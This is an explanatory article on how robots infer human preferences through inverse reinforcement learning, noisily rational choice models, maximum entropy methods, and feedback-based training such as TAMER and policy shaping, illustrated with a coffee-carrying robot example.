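# How Robots Learn What People Value from Interaction and Feedback

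## What a robot must assume to learn what a person wants

Reward learning is a branch of robotics and machine learning that studies how a machine can work out what a person wants from what that person does. A typical example is a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a table that has a laptop on it. The owner asked only for coffee. Most owners would also rather the robot didn't carry the cup over the keyboard, but few would think to say so, and nobody could list every such wish. One reason people leave these wishes out, according to *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), is that the world around them already satisfies them, which makes them easy to forget. A robot that works from the instruction alone cannot infer them. In an example from *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024), a cautious user wants the robot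 to "avoid electronics" but never says so, and the system therefore discards the laptop as irrelevant to the task.

The robot has to infer the missing wish from other evidence, such as a demonstration, a push on its arm, or a choice between two movements. The methods for doing this share a vocabulary, most of it from reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a program learns to act to get a high score. A *state* is a snapshot of the situation, such as the positions and velocities of the arm's joints. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as applying a torque to each joint. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and a *trajectory*, written ξ, is the resulting sequence of states and actions, such as one complete trip with the cup.

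A *feature*, written φ, is a measurable property of behaviour that may matter to the person. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulated the coffee task with four features that mattered: the cup's horizontal distance from the laptop, its horizontal distance from the person, its height above the table, and how upright it stayed. (They also put an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker on the table, which did not matter.) The *weights*, θ, are numbers saying how much the person cares about each feature. A *reward function* R scores a trajectory by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up:

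$$R(\xi) = \theta \cdot \phi(\xi) = \theta_1\phi_1(\xi) + \theta_2\phi_2(\xi) + \dots$$

The robot can measure φ, but only the owner knows θ, so learning what the owner wants means estimating θ. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues treat θ as a hidden part of the state and note that it differs between people and can change from day to day. The weighted sum goes back at least to *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), in which Abbeel and Ng considered tasks like driving, where a person can show the right trade-offs but would struggle to write them down. Merker and her co-authors still used it in October 2026.

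The main reason to estimate θ rather than copy the movement is that a reward function carries over to new situations. In an example from Losey and colleagues, a person pushes the robot's arm closer to one table, and a robot that has learned the reward will also move closer to a second table without being corrected about it.

### Values, preferences and rewards

Values, preferences and rewards are different things. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes values as the concepts people use to judge things, such as helpfulness, beauty or health. A preference carries much less information, because it ranks one option above another without including the reason. On this account, people construct preferences from their values and reasons, often on the spot. A reward carries even less information, because it is only a number in a program. The coffee owner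 may value other people's property and so prefer that the cup take the longer way round. An engineer may represent this as a penalty of 3 for passing the laptop.

Each step loses something. The penalty of 3 implies an exchange rate between the laptop and every other feature in the sum, but Tan and colleagues argue that people sometimes have no such rate, because the goods at stake are too different to trade off. This hardly matters for a cup of coffee, but it matters more when someone describes a system as having learned "human values". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with values and finds that 79% never define the term, while 82% use preferences as a stand-in for it. The first figure is rough, since the annotators agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper defined values. The sample also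 grew out of four papers on learning from human feedback, mostly about language models. But the habit is the same in robotics, where nearly all of this work uses "values" to mean the weights θ that a robot infers.

The word "implicit" is similarly ambiguous. It can describe a value, as when the owner cares about the laptop but has never said so, or a signal, as when the owner does something revealing without meaning to instruct anybody. The usage for signals comes from research on search engines, where, as *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) explains, people show what they find relevant while doing their own task, and may not know that the system is learning from it. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) gives household examples: a person grimaces at a robot that is cleaning badly, or quietly cleans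 the spot again afterwards. The signal can even be a brain response, which *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) decoded and used to train a simulated arm to pick things up and place them around obstacles. A deliberate signal can also concern a value that nobody has stated, as when an owner shoves the arm away from the laptop. It is therefore clearer to call the value "unstated" and to keep "implicit feedback" for behaviour not meant as instruction.

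### Why watching is not enough

Suppose the robot watches the owner carry the cup the long way round the laptop. The most obvious explanation is that the owner wants to keep the laptop safe. Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour in this way is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, and the first algorithms for it date from around 2000. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts by describing all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, because there is generally more than one. For example, a simulated robot in a study by Shah and colleagues found a toy train running and one battery missing, and it could hardly distinguish a person who wants the train to run from a person who dislikes batteries.

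That ambiguity remains even if the person acts perfectly. A worse one appears once the person might not. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split behaviour into a reward function and a *planner*, meaning whatever it is in a person that turns wants into acts. They then prove that for any behaviour and any reward function at all, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. For the coffee owner, at least these accounts fit the long path equally well:

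- The owner wants the laptop safe and is good at getting what they want.
- The owner wants the laptop soaked and reliably does the opposite of what would achieve it.
- The owner wants nothing in particular and goes the long way by reflex.

Watching the person for longer does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already has complete knowledge of the person's policy. They argue that choosing the simplest account would favour the wrong ones, since the reflex account has a shorter description than any account with realistic human biases, and the perverse account is about as short as the sensible one. This argument is less certain than the theorem, because the length of a description depends on the language used to write it. They compare their result to Hume's point that no set of facts about what is the case settles what ought to be.

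People infer what others want all the time, and they largely agree about who is being foolish, so this result does not show that such inference is impossible. People must bring shared assumptions to the task, which a robot lacks until an engineer writes them in. The program has to include some assumption about what the person was choosing among, how choices follow from goals, and how noisy the choices are.

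### The noisily rational model

One formula supplies all of these answers in most of the field. In the version that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use as a common frame for many kinds of feedback, the person picks an option c from a *choice set* C with probability

$$P(c \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta R(c')}}$$

Here R(c) is the reward of the robot behaviour that option c represents. This is the *noisily rational model*, also known as Boltzmann rationality. The person is exponentially more likely to choose options with higher reward, and the *rationality parameter* β measures how reliably they pick the better one. They choose at random when β = 0 and almost always choose the best option when β is large. Only differences in reward matter, so the person chooses almost at random between two nearly equal options and rarely makes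 a mistake when the gap is large.

The robot often has to guess the choice set, C. If it shows the owner two movements and asks which is better, C contains those two. But when the owner demonstrates a movement, the robot doesn't see the alternatives, so it usually assumes the owner chose from every trajectory they could have demonstrated. Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot can get this set wrong and therefore infer the reward less accurately.

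*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) collects several derivations of the exponential form from economics and information theory. The best known, due to the psychologist Duncan Luce, assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that how many times likelier a person is to pick A than B should not depend on the other options. If better options must also get higher probability, and only the difference in reward matters, then the exponential is the only form possible with three or more options. With just two, other increasing functions also satisfy the assumptions. Pitis is also asking how an artificial agent *should* choose. The derivations make the formula a principled default, but whether real people follow it is an empirical question. Psychologists have long known that people make systematic errors, which random noise does not capture.

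Given a model of how wants produce choices, Bayes' rule runs it backwards. The robot begins with a *belief*, a probability P(R) for each reward function the person might have, and after seeing the choice c it updates to

$$P(R \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P(c \mid R')\,P(R')}$$

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced this approach. The more likely a reward function makes the observed choice, relative to other reward functions, the more credible it becomes.

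### One choice between two paths

The coffee task is small enough to work through by hand. Let there be two paths and two features: the length of the path, and whether it endangers the laptop (1 if so, 0 if not). The short path has length 1 and passes the laptop. The long path has length 2 and avoids it. Every owner loses 1 point per unit of length. A careful owner loses 3 more if the cup endangers the laptop, and an indifferent owner loses nothing more. The weights are therefore (−1, −3) for the careful owner and (−1, 0) for the indifferent one, which gives these rewards:

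| | Short path | Long path |
|---|---|---|
| Careful owner | −4 | −2 |
| Indifferent owner | −1 | −2 |

The robot starts out undecided, with probability 0.5 on each kind of owner, and then sees the owner take the long path. With β = 1, a careful owner does this with probability e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.88, and an indifferent owner with probability e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.27. Because the two kinds began equally likely, the new belief in "careful" is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) ≈ 0.77. Other values of β give quite different answers:

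| Assumed β | Chance a careful owner goes long | Chance an indifferent owner goes long | Belief in "careful" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.550 | 0.475 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.77 |
| 5 | over 0.999 | 0.007 | 0.99 |

The owner did the same thing in every row. At β = 0.1, the robot expects even an indifferent owner to take the long way nearly half the time, so seeing one long trip tells it little. At β = 5, it expects an indifferent owner to almost never do this, so one trip makes it almost sure that the owner is not indifferent. A robot that assumes β = 0.1 would need to see about 34 long trips in a row to become as sure as a robot that assumes β = 5 becomes after one.

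The amount of noise the robot assumes determines how much it learns from one act, and a wrong assumption can seriously mislead it. Suppose an owner is indifferent and erratic, with a true β of 0.1, but the robot assumes a β of 5. On nearly half of all first trips, the owner will happen to go the long way, and the robot will conclude with 99% confidence that the owner is careful. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) observes that standard practice is nonetheless to fix β at one value for all feedback, and proposes varying it with the expected reliability of each answer.

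The other assumptions matter just as much. If a chair was blocking the short path, the owner had no choice to make, and the robot's belief in "careful" should stay at 0.5. If the robot counts ten almost identical short paths past the laptop as separate options, then at β = 1 its belief in "careful" rises to 0.92 instead of 0.77, although the owner faced the same decision. Pitis identifies this sensitivity to near-duplicates as the main weakness of the independence assumption. And if the owner were the perverse character who reliably prefers the worse option, which amounts to setting β to −1, the long path would lower the belief in "careful" to 0.14. The owner's behaviour doesn't rule out that setting, so the engineer rules it out by assuming that β is positive.

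Even with these assumptions, choices don't determine β and the size of the rewards separately. Doubling every number in the reward table and halving β leaves each probability unchanged, so, as Pitis notes, a claim about the right β means nothing until somebody fixes the scale of the rewards. An unknown overall scale is harmless, because doubling every weight doesn't change which path is best. But the ambiguity matters when attention varies between features. In an earlier paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu give each feature its own β to represent how consistently the person attends to it. The robot can then learn only the product of each weight and its β from demonstrations. A careful owner who is concentrating on keeping the cup upright and has forgotten the laptop behaves just like an owner who doesn't mind about the laptop. At β = 1 for path length, both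 take the short path about 73% of the time. The robot can't distinguish them from their demonstrations, though only the second owner would be content to have it carry coffee over the keyboard.

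## Inferring goals from demonstrations, 1998–2008

The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. As Ramachandran and Amir restate it, an observer must find the reward function behind someone's behaviour, given a record of that behaviour in varied circumstances, a record of what the person could sense, and a model of the environment. Control engineers had already studied a narrower version. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) trace it to 1964, when Kalman posed the "inverse optimal control" problem and solved it for systems with a single input.

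In 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell moved the question into the standard setting of reinforcement learning, the *Markov decision process*. It consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the person takes action a₁ in every state. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer by Jordan Alexander, gives Ng and Russell's test for whether a reward function R makes this behaviour optimal:

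$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

Here R lists the reward of each state, and P_a holds the transition probabilities for action a. The expression (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the person can expect from each state by continuing to take a₁. The inequality therefore means that switching to another action never leads, on average, to a better state.

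If R is zero in every state, the left side is zero and the test passes whatever the person did, because no other actions would have earned more reward. A reward of 7 in every state also passes.

The more plausible solutions are also numerous. In the coffee example, the owner's two paths have lengths 1 and 2, and only the shorter one endangers the laptop. If the owner always takes the longer path, this shows only that the reward weight on length is at least as high as the weight on danger. With a penalty of 1 per unit of length, any laptop penalty of at least 1 fits, so 3 fits as well as 300. The behavior also fits an owner who doesn't care about the laptop and enjoys long walks.

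*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* used rules of thumb to choose among reward functions that explained the behaviour equally well. One rule is to choose the reward function that separates the observed behaviour most sharply from the alternatives, within some limit on the size of the rewards. Another is to favour small rewards that are zero in most states. Both fit into a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly, but neither has much to do with what people want. If each weight in the coffee example may range from −10 to 10, the sharpest separation comes from weights of 10 per unit of length and −10 for the laptop. Adding a penalty for large weights either leaves that answer unchanged or, if the penalty is high enough, sets the weights back to zero.

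More varied demonstrations help more than a better rule for choosing among rewards that fit equally well. If the detour at another table is 5 units longer and the owner still takes it, the penalty must be at least 5. Amin, Jiang and Singh studied this idea in 2017 with an agent that performs a sequence of tasks for a person and receives a demonstration whenever its behaviour surprises that person. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch later showed that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity. Their result applies to behaviour that is partly random. If the expert always acts optimally, a reward of zero everywhere still fits the demonstrations, however many tables they cover.

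### Matching behaviour without finding the weights

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng found a way to do without the true reward. They assumed that it is a weighted sum of known features, and summarised each policy π by its *feature expectations*, meaning the discounted total of each feature that the policy produces on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

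Since each state earns θ · φ(s), the whole policy earns θ · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same reward under every possible θ. If the match is only approximate, the loss is small:

$$|\theta \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - \theta \cdot \mu_E| \le \|\theta\|_2 \, \|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

Here μ_E is the expert's feature expectations, π̃ is the robot's policy, and ε is the distance between μ_E and the feature expectations of π̃. The last step assumes that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, a convention that only fixes their scale.

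The algorithm searches for such a policy in a loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

Suppose the coffee owner takes the long path on nine trips out of ten. Ignoring discounting, the owner's averages are 1.9 for length and 0.1 for danger. The robot starts with the short path, whose features are 1 and 1. The weights that give the owner the largest advantage over that path are about 0.71 for length and −0.71 for danger, and the best policy for those weights is the long path, with features 2 and 0. The owner's averages now lie on the line between the features of the robot's two policies, so no weights make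 the owner better than both, and the loop stops. The robot can then match the owner's averages exactly by choosing a path at random before each trip, with a 90% chance of taking the long one.

The weights it found along the way include a bonus for length, which is wrong for every owner in the example. The guarantee still holds. A careful owner would score the robot's behaviour at −2.2 on average and an indifferent one at −1.9, exactly what each would give their own behaviour. But the robot also carries coffee past the laptop on one trip in ten, because the owner did, although a careful owner would have scored −2 by never doing so. And because the weights are wrong about length, they are a poor guide at a different table, even though transfer to new situations was supposed to be an advantage of learning rewards.

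Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop always ends, and that the number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features k rather than the number of states. It suffices to have

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations to succeed with probability 1 − δ. This is a worst-case bound and a very loose one. For 15 features, 95% confidence and a loss of at most a tenth of the largest possible total reward, it asks for about 19,000 demonstrations.

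Their driving simulation had 15 features. These recorded which of three lanes or two verges the car was in, and the distance to the nearest car in its lane. The car moved at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, so it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. One author gave a single two-minute demonstration of each of five driving styles, some of them deliberately bad. After 30 rounds of the algorithm, the authors picked a policy by inspection.

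| Style shown | Teacher's time in collision | Learned policy's time in collision | Learned weight on collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Right verge, returning to the road to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
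| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

The learned policies reproduced each style recognisably but not exactly. For example, the nasty teacher spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, while the learned policy spent 32%. Abbeel and Ng could not measure performance against a true reward because nobody had written one down. They report that the weights mostly make intuitive sense, but their theory guarantees nothing about them. That caution is sensible, because in the last row the driver was ignoring other cars, yet the weight on hitting them came out slightly positive.

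### Letting the expert make mistakes

The coffee owner who takes the short way once in ten trips is a problem for any method that assumes perfect behaviour. A perfect chooser takes both paths only if they are equally good, so only rewards that make the owner indifferent between them fit the behaviour, even though the other nine trips suggest a preference. Abbeel and Ng's matching handles this by mixing policies, but many mixtures usually have the same averages. For example, an owner who always passes 30 centimetres from the laptop has the same average distance as one who alternates between 10 and 50.

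Ramachandran and Amir dealt with mistakes in 2007 by treating each action as noisily rational. The probability of taking action a in state s rises exponentially with Q*(s, a), the total reward to expect from taking a now and acting perfectly afterwards:

$$P(a \mid s, R) \propto e^{\alpha Q^*(s, a, R)}$$

The parameter α has the same role as β. The robot multiplies these probabilities over all the observed steps to get the likelihood of the whole demonstration, then uses Bayes' rule to update its initial belief, or *prior*. The all-zero reward predicts that the owner will choose at random, so it now becomes less probable relative to any reward that better predicts the demonstration.

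The prior also makes explicit the assumptions behind the earlier tie-breaking rules. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, for an optimal and fully known policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, in which most rewards are likely to be close to zero. An engineer can therefore check whether that assumption suits the task and choose another prior if it doesn't. For a task with one goal, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior in which a few states have high rewards and the rest have low ones.

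They also proved that a robot doesn't need to decide which reward function is right before acting. To minimise its expected loss, it should average the reward functions, weighted by its belief in each, and act optimally for that average. In the coffee example, a robot that assigns probability 0.77 to its owner being careful would use a laptop penalty of 0.77 × 3 ≈ 2.3. This exceeds the one extra unit of length, so the robot takes the longer route, as it would at any probability above one-third.

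In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, this method estimated the true rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and produced better policies. The experiments provide little evidence about human error, though, because the demonstrators were programs. One had stopped learning shortly before reaching the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead.

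### Maximum entropy and the taxi drivers

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from Abbeel and Ng's matching condition and asked which of the many matching behaviours to choose. Their answer was the one with the greatest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It matches the expert's average features and otherwise shows no preference among trajectories. Maximising entropy under that constraint makes the logarithm of each trajectory's probability a weighted sum of its features, plus a constant. So, when actions have predictable results,

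$$P(\xi \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot \phi(\xi)}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the noisily rational model again, with whole trajectories as the options and β fixed at 1.

The method chooses the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The slope of this objective is the expert's average features minus the model's, so the two match at the optimum and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still holds. For the owner who goes the long way nine times in ten, the long path must be nine times as probable as the short one, so its reward must be higher by ln 9 ≈ 2.2. If each unit of length lowers the reward by 1, the laptop penalty is about 3.2. Because the owner occasionally makes mistakes, the method can estimate the penalty instead of only showing that it is at least 1. The estimate depends on the assumed noise, though. With β = 0.5, the same ten trips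 imply a penalty of about 5.4.

Putting noise on whole trajectories gives different predictions from putting it on each action. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. Noise on trajectories gives each route a probability of one-third. With noise on actions, the driver first picks one of two directions, so the separate route gets one-half and the other two get one-quarter each, and these probabilities change for the return trip. Ziebart and colleagues consider this a defect of action-based models, because the best route may not be the most probable. Their own model's predictions depend instead on how many near-identical routes the engineer counts.

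They tested it on 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh who were not trying to teach anyone. Over 12 weeks, they collected GPS traces covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 quantities, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. They trained the models on a fifth of the usable trips and tested how well each predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

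| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Routes at least 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noise on each action | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Noise on each action, then cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The 2006 maximum margin model looks for weights that make the observed routes clearly better than all others. The maximum entropy model beat every rival by a statistically significant amount, but assuming that drivers take the fastest route achieved most of the same accuracy. The gain is clearer in the probabilities assigned to real routes, where the maximum entropy model's geometric mean was nearly three times the action-based model's.

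Ziebart and colleagues fitted a single set of weights to all 25 drivers, so those weights may not describe any individual driver. They also compared each route only with a limited class of reasonably good routes, which saved computing time but meant defining the alternatives by hand. Their practical formula is only approximate when actions have uncertain results, as a robot's often do, because it assumes this randomness has little effect on behaviour.

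### What the methods took for granted

All of these methods treat the expert as someone who is just doing the task. *Showing versus Doing* (2016) calls this "doing" and contrasts it with "showing", where a person changes the demonstration to make it more instructive. Ramachandran and Amir also multiply probabilities in a way that requires the expert's way of acting never to change, which rules out a person who learns, tires or reacts to the robot. Whoever sets up the problem supplies the features, at least in the methods that use a weighted sum. The methods that include noise set its level with a single fixed number, and the goal stays the same throughout the demonstrations.

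Robot researchers still start from most of this list. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues keep the weighted sum, a set of candidate features supplied in advance, a fixed θ, and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning as the last step of their method, but they replace the single noise level with one per feature. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from MIT and New York University, keeps the 2008 formula with its one implied noise level but drops the assumption that the robot has the right features. A person can add, broaden or remove features by talking to the robot. In both papers, the person knows that the robot is learning, and Merker and her co-authors even tell people which features to think about in a second round of demonstrations. Yet the formula for how people produce demonstrations still describes someone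 doing the task and has no term for the wish to teach.

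## Learning from praise and punishment, 2001–2019

Some tasks are too hard for people to demonstrate. A robot may have too many joints to steer with a simple controller, or the task may require an expert, like flying a helicopter. But someone who can't do a task can often tell whether a robot is doing it well. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, made this argument for training by feedback, in which a person presses one button for "good" and another for "bad" while the robot acts.

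Pressing a button is easier than giving a demonstration, but a press is more ambiguous. If the owner presses "good" while the robot carries coffee round the laptop, the press could refer to the whole route or to the last half-second of movement. It could also mean only that the robot is doing better than yesterday.

Early systems treated people's praise and punishment as reward in the ordinary sense of reinforcement learning, a quantity to maximize. One was Cobot, a software agent that Isbell and colleagues introduced in 2001. It operated in an online chat world called LambdaMOO and learned how to join in from the reactions of many users.

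### Sophie's Kitchen

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested whether people use a reward button in the way these algorithms were designed for. They built a video game, Sophie's Kitchen, in which a simulated robot, Sophie, learns to bake a cake. It has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The game has about 10,000 states, and some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt. Sophie used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the total reward expected from each action in each state.

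Eighteen people used a mouse to train Sophie. At any moment they could send a message between −1 and 1, and they could click on an object to show that the message was about it. Participants were told that these messages were feedback and that they could not tell Sophie what to do. They earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone after training. All but one taught Sophie the task.

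In reinforcement learning, a reward always applies to what has just happened, but many participants used it to indicate what should happen next. The clearest evidence is that 15 of the 18 participants praised an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie was facing the shelf. Nothing useful had yet happened to either object, so the praise could only be a hint to pick it up. The hint didn't work, because the algorithm ignored which object people clicked on and credited the reward to whatever Sophie had just done.

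Participants also gave more praise than blame, and on average 69.8% of their messages were positive. Most participants already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so its improvement doesn't explain the bias. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage Sophie, or that they stopped scolding it because it didn't visibly react, but they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. Either way, an algorithm that treats the messages as accurate ratings will overrate much of Sophie's early behaviour.

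People also adapted to the learner. Many tried clicking on objects, noticed that it made no difference and stopped. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, and participants said in interviews that they had realised their feedback was helping. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie’s Kitchen* project summary concludes from this that a robot should show what it is about to do, for example by looking at an object first, and reports that an agent designed around these teaching habits learns faster.

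### A judgement of each action

Knox and Stone's system is called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for a good move may come much later, and the algorithm must work out which move earned it. A person watching has already thought about the consequences, so a "good" straight after a move can serve as a judgment of that move. TAMER learns to predict this judgment from features of the state and action, then takes the action it predicts the person will rate highest, without adding up future praise.

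In the simplest version, the prediction is a weighted sum w · f, where f lists the features. After each press of value h, the program adjusts the weights by

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(h - w \cdot f)\,f$$

where α is a small step size. Praise beyond what the model predicted raises the weights on whatever features were present. If nobody presses anything, the weights stay as they are, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention. These weights describe what earns praise, which is different from the θ of inverse reinforcement learning. An owner may praise a left turn because it leads away from the laptop, and a model that has learned to expect praise for left turns could be wrong at the next table.

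Human reactions are also slow compared with a robot's decisions. Knox and Stone assume that nobody responds in under 0.2 seconds, and one of their test tasks, a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, involves a new action about every 0.15 seconds. TAMER therefore divides each press among recent actions. If p(x) is the probability density of a delay of x seconds, an action that began tᵢ seconds ago and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds ago receives the share

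$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} p(x)\,dx$$

For the car, Knox and Stone treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If a press arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit. The action before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

Nine people trained TAMER to play the puzzle game Tetris. After two practice runs, their agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. The closest comparable earlier method cleared 5 lines at that stage and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Methods that search directly for a good policy eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they learned nothing in the first 500 games. In the car task, the 19 trainers' agents beat a well-tuned standard algorithm for about five attempts, then matched it. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the others. Human judgement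 therefore produced competent agents quickly, but not expert ones. Most Tetris trainers stopped by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve their agents further.

### A label that may be wrong

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) uses only the sign of the feedback signal, not its size. It treats each button press as a label, "right" or "wrong", on whether the action was the best one available. It assumes that each label is correct with probability C and that mistakes are independent of each other.

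Suppose an action has received r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones. If the action really is optimal, the probability of those labels is proportional to C^r(1−C)^w. If it isn't, the probability is proportional to (1−C)^r C^w. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{optimal}) = \frac{C^r(1-C)^w}{C^r(1-C)^w + (1-C)^r C^w}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by C^w(1−C)^w leaves only the difference Δ = r − w:

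$$P(\text{optimal}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With three more approvals than disapprovals and C = 0.8, this probability is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008) ≈ 0.98. With C = 0.55, it is 0.166 / (0.166 + 0.091) ≈ 0.65. Each approval multiplies the odds by C/(1−C), which is 4 for the more reliable teacher and about 1.2 for the other. The less reliable teacher would need 21 net approvals to make the robot equally sure. This formula is the noisily rational model with two options. If the correct label is worth 1 and the incorrect one 0, then β = ln(C/(1−C)), or about 1.4 and 0.2 for the two teachers.

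The formula takes C as given, so it can produce odd scores. At C = 0.8, an action with 103 approvals and 100 disapprovals scores 0.98, the same as an action with three approvals and no disapprovals. But the first action's mixed record suggests that C is actually close to 0.5.

Griffith and colleagues combine these labels with what the robot learns from ordinary rewards by multiplying the two sets of probabilities. They tested the method on very small versions of the arcade games Pac-Man and Frogger. A score of 0 means no gain over learning without feedback, and 1 is the highest possible score. When a simulated teacher labelled every action correctly, the method scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, against 0.58 and 0.16 for the best competing method. When the teacher labelled half the actions and got 80% of the labels right, the method still scored highest in Frogger, but in Pac-Man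 it scored 0.13, against 0.25 for a method that adds feedback as a bonus when choosing actions.

When the true value of C was 0.8, a learner that assumed 0.55 made almost no use of the feedback, while assuming 1.0 sped up learning. Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can still lead to bad policies, especially when feedback is rare.

The simulated teacher made mistakes at random, so these results are weak evidence about the effects of human error. A person who misunderstands the game may mislabel the same action every time, and each repetition then reinforces the error in what the robot learns.

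### What silence means

Policy shaping, like TAMER, learns nothing about the person's wishes when the person gives no feedback. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, argue that silence can be as informative as explicit feedback, depending on the trainer's habits. Many dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and withhold them otherwise, so their silence means "wrong", whereas silence from a trainer who only scolds means "right".

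In their model, the trainer first judges whether the action was correct, and gets this wrong with probability ε. The trainer then stays silent with probability μ₊ after judging the action correct, or μ₋ after judging it incorrect. The chances of silence are therefore

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu_+ + \varepsilon\mu_-$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{incorrect}) = \varepsilon\mu_+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu_-$$

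With ε = 0.05 and even odds to begin with, one silence has very different effects:

| Trainer | μ₊ | μ₋ | Silence after a correct action | Silence after an incorrect action | Belief that the action was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Mostly scolds | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Does both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Loftin and colleagues' algorithm I-SABL infers during training which kind of trainer a robot has, since this is rarely known in advance. In some situations, explicit feedback soon shows which action is right, and the robot can then check whether the trainer tends to stay silent after right actions or wrong ones.

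They studied these habits with a game in which people train a virtual dog to run towards a rat that may appear from any of 12 places. In two studies, volunteers mainly praised the dog in 125 sessions, both praised and scolded it in 93, mainly scolded it in 6 and rarely responded in 3. Paid online workers both praised and scolded in 446 of 519 sessions. Recruitment probably explains much of this difference. Some volunteers came from dog-training communities, and in one study people with more dog-training experience were more likely to rely on praise. Among the workers, replacing the dog with a robot made no significant difference.

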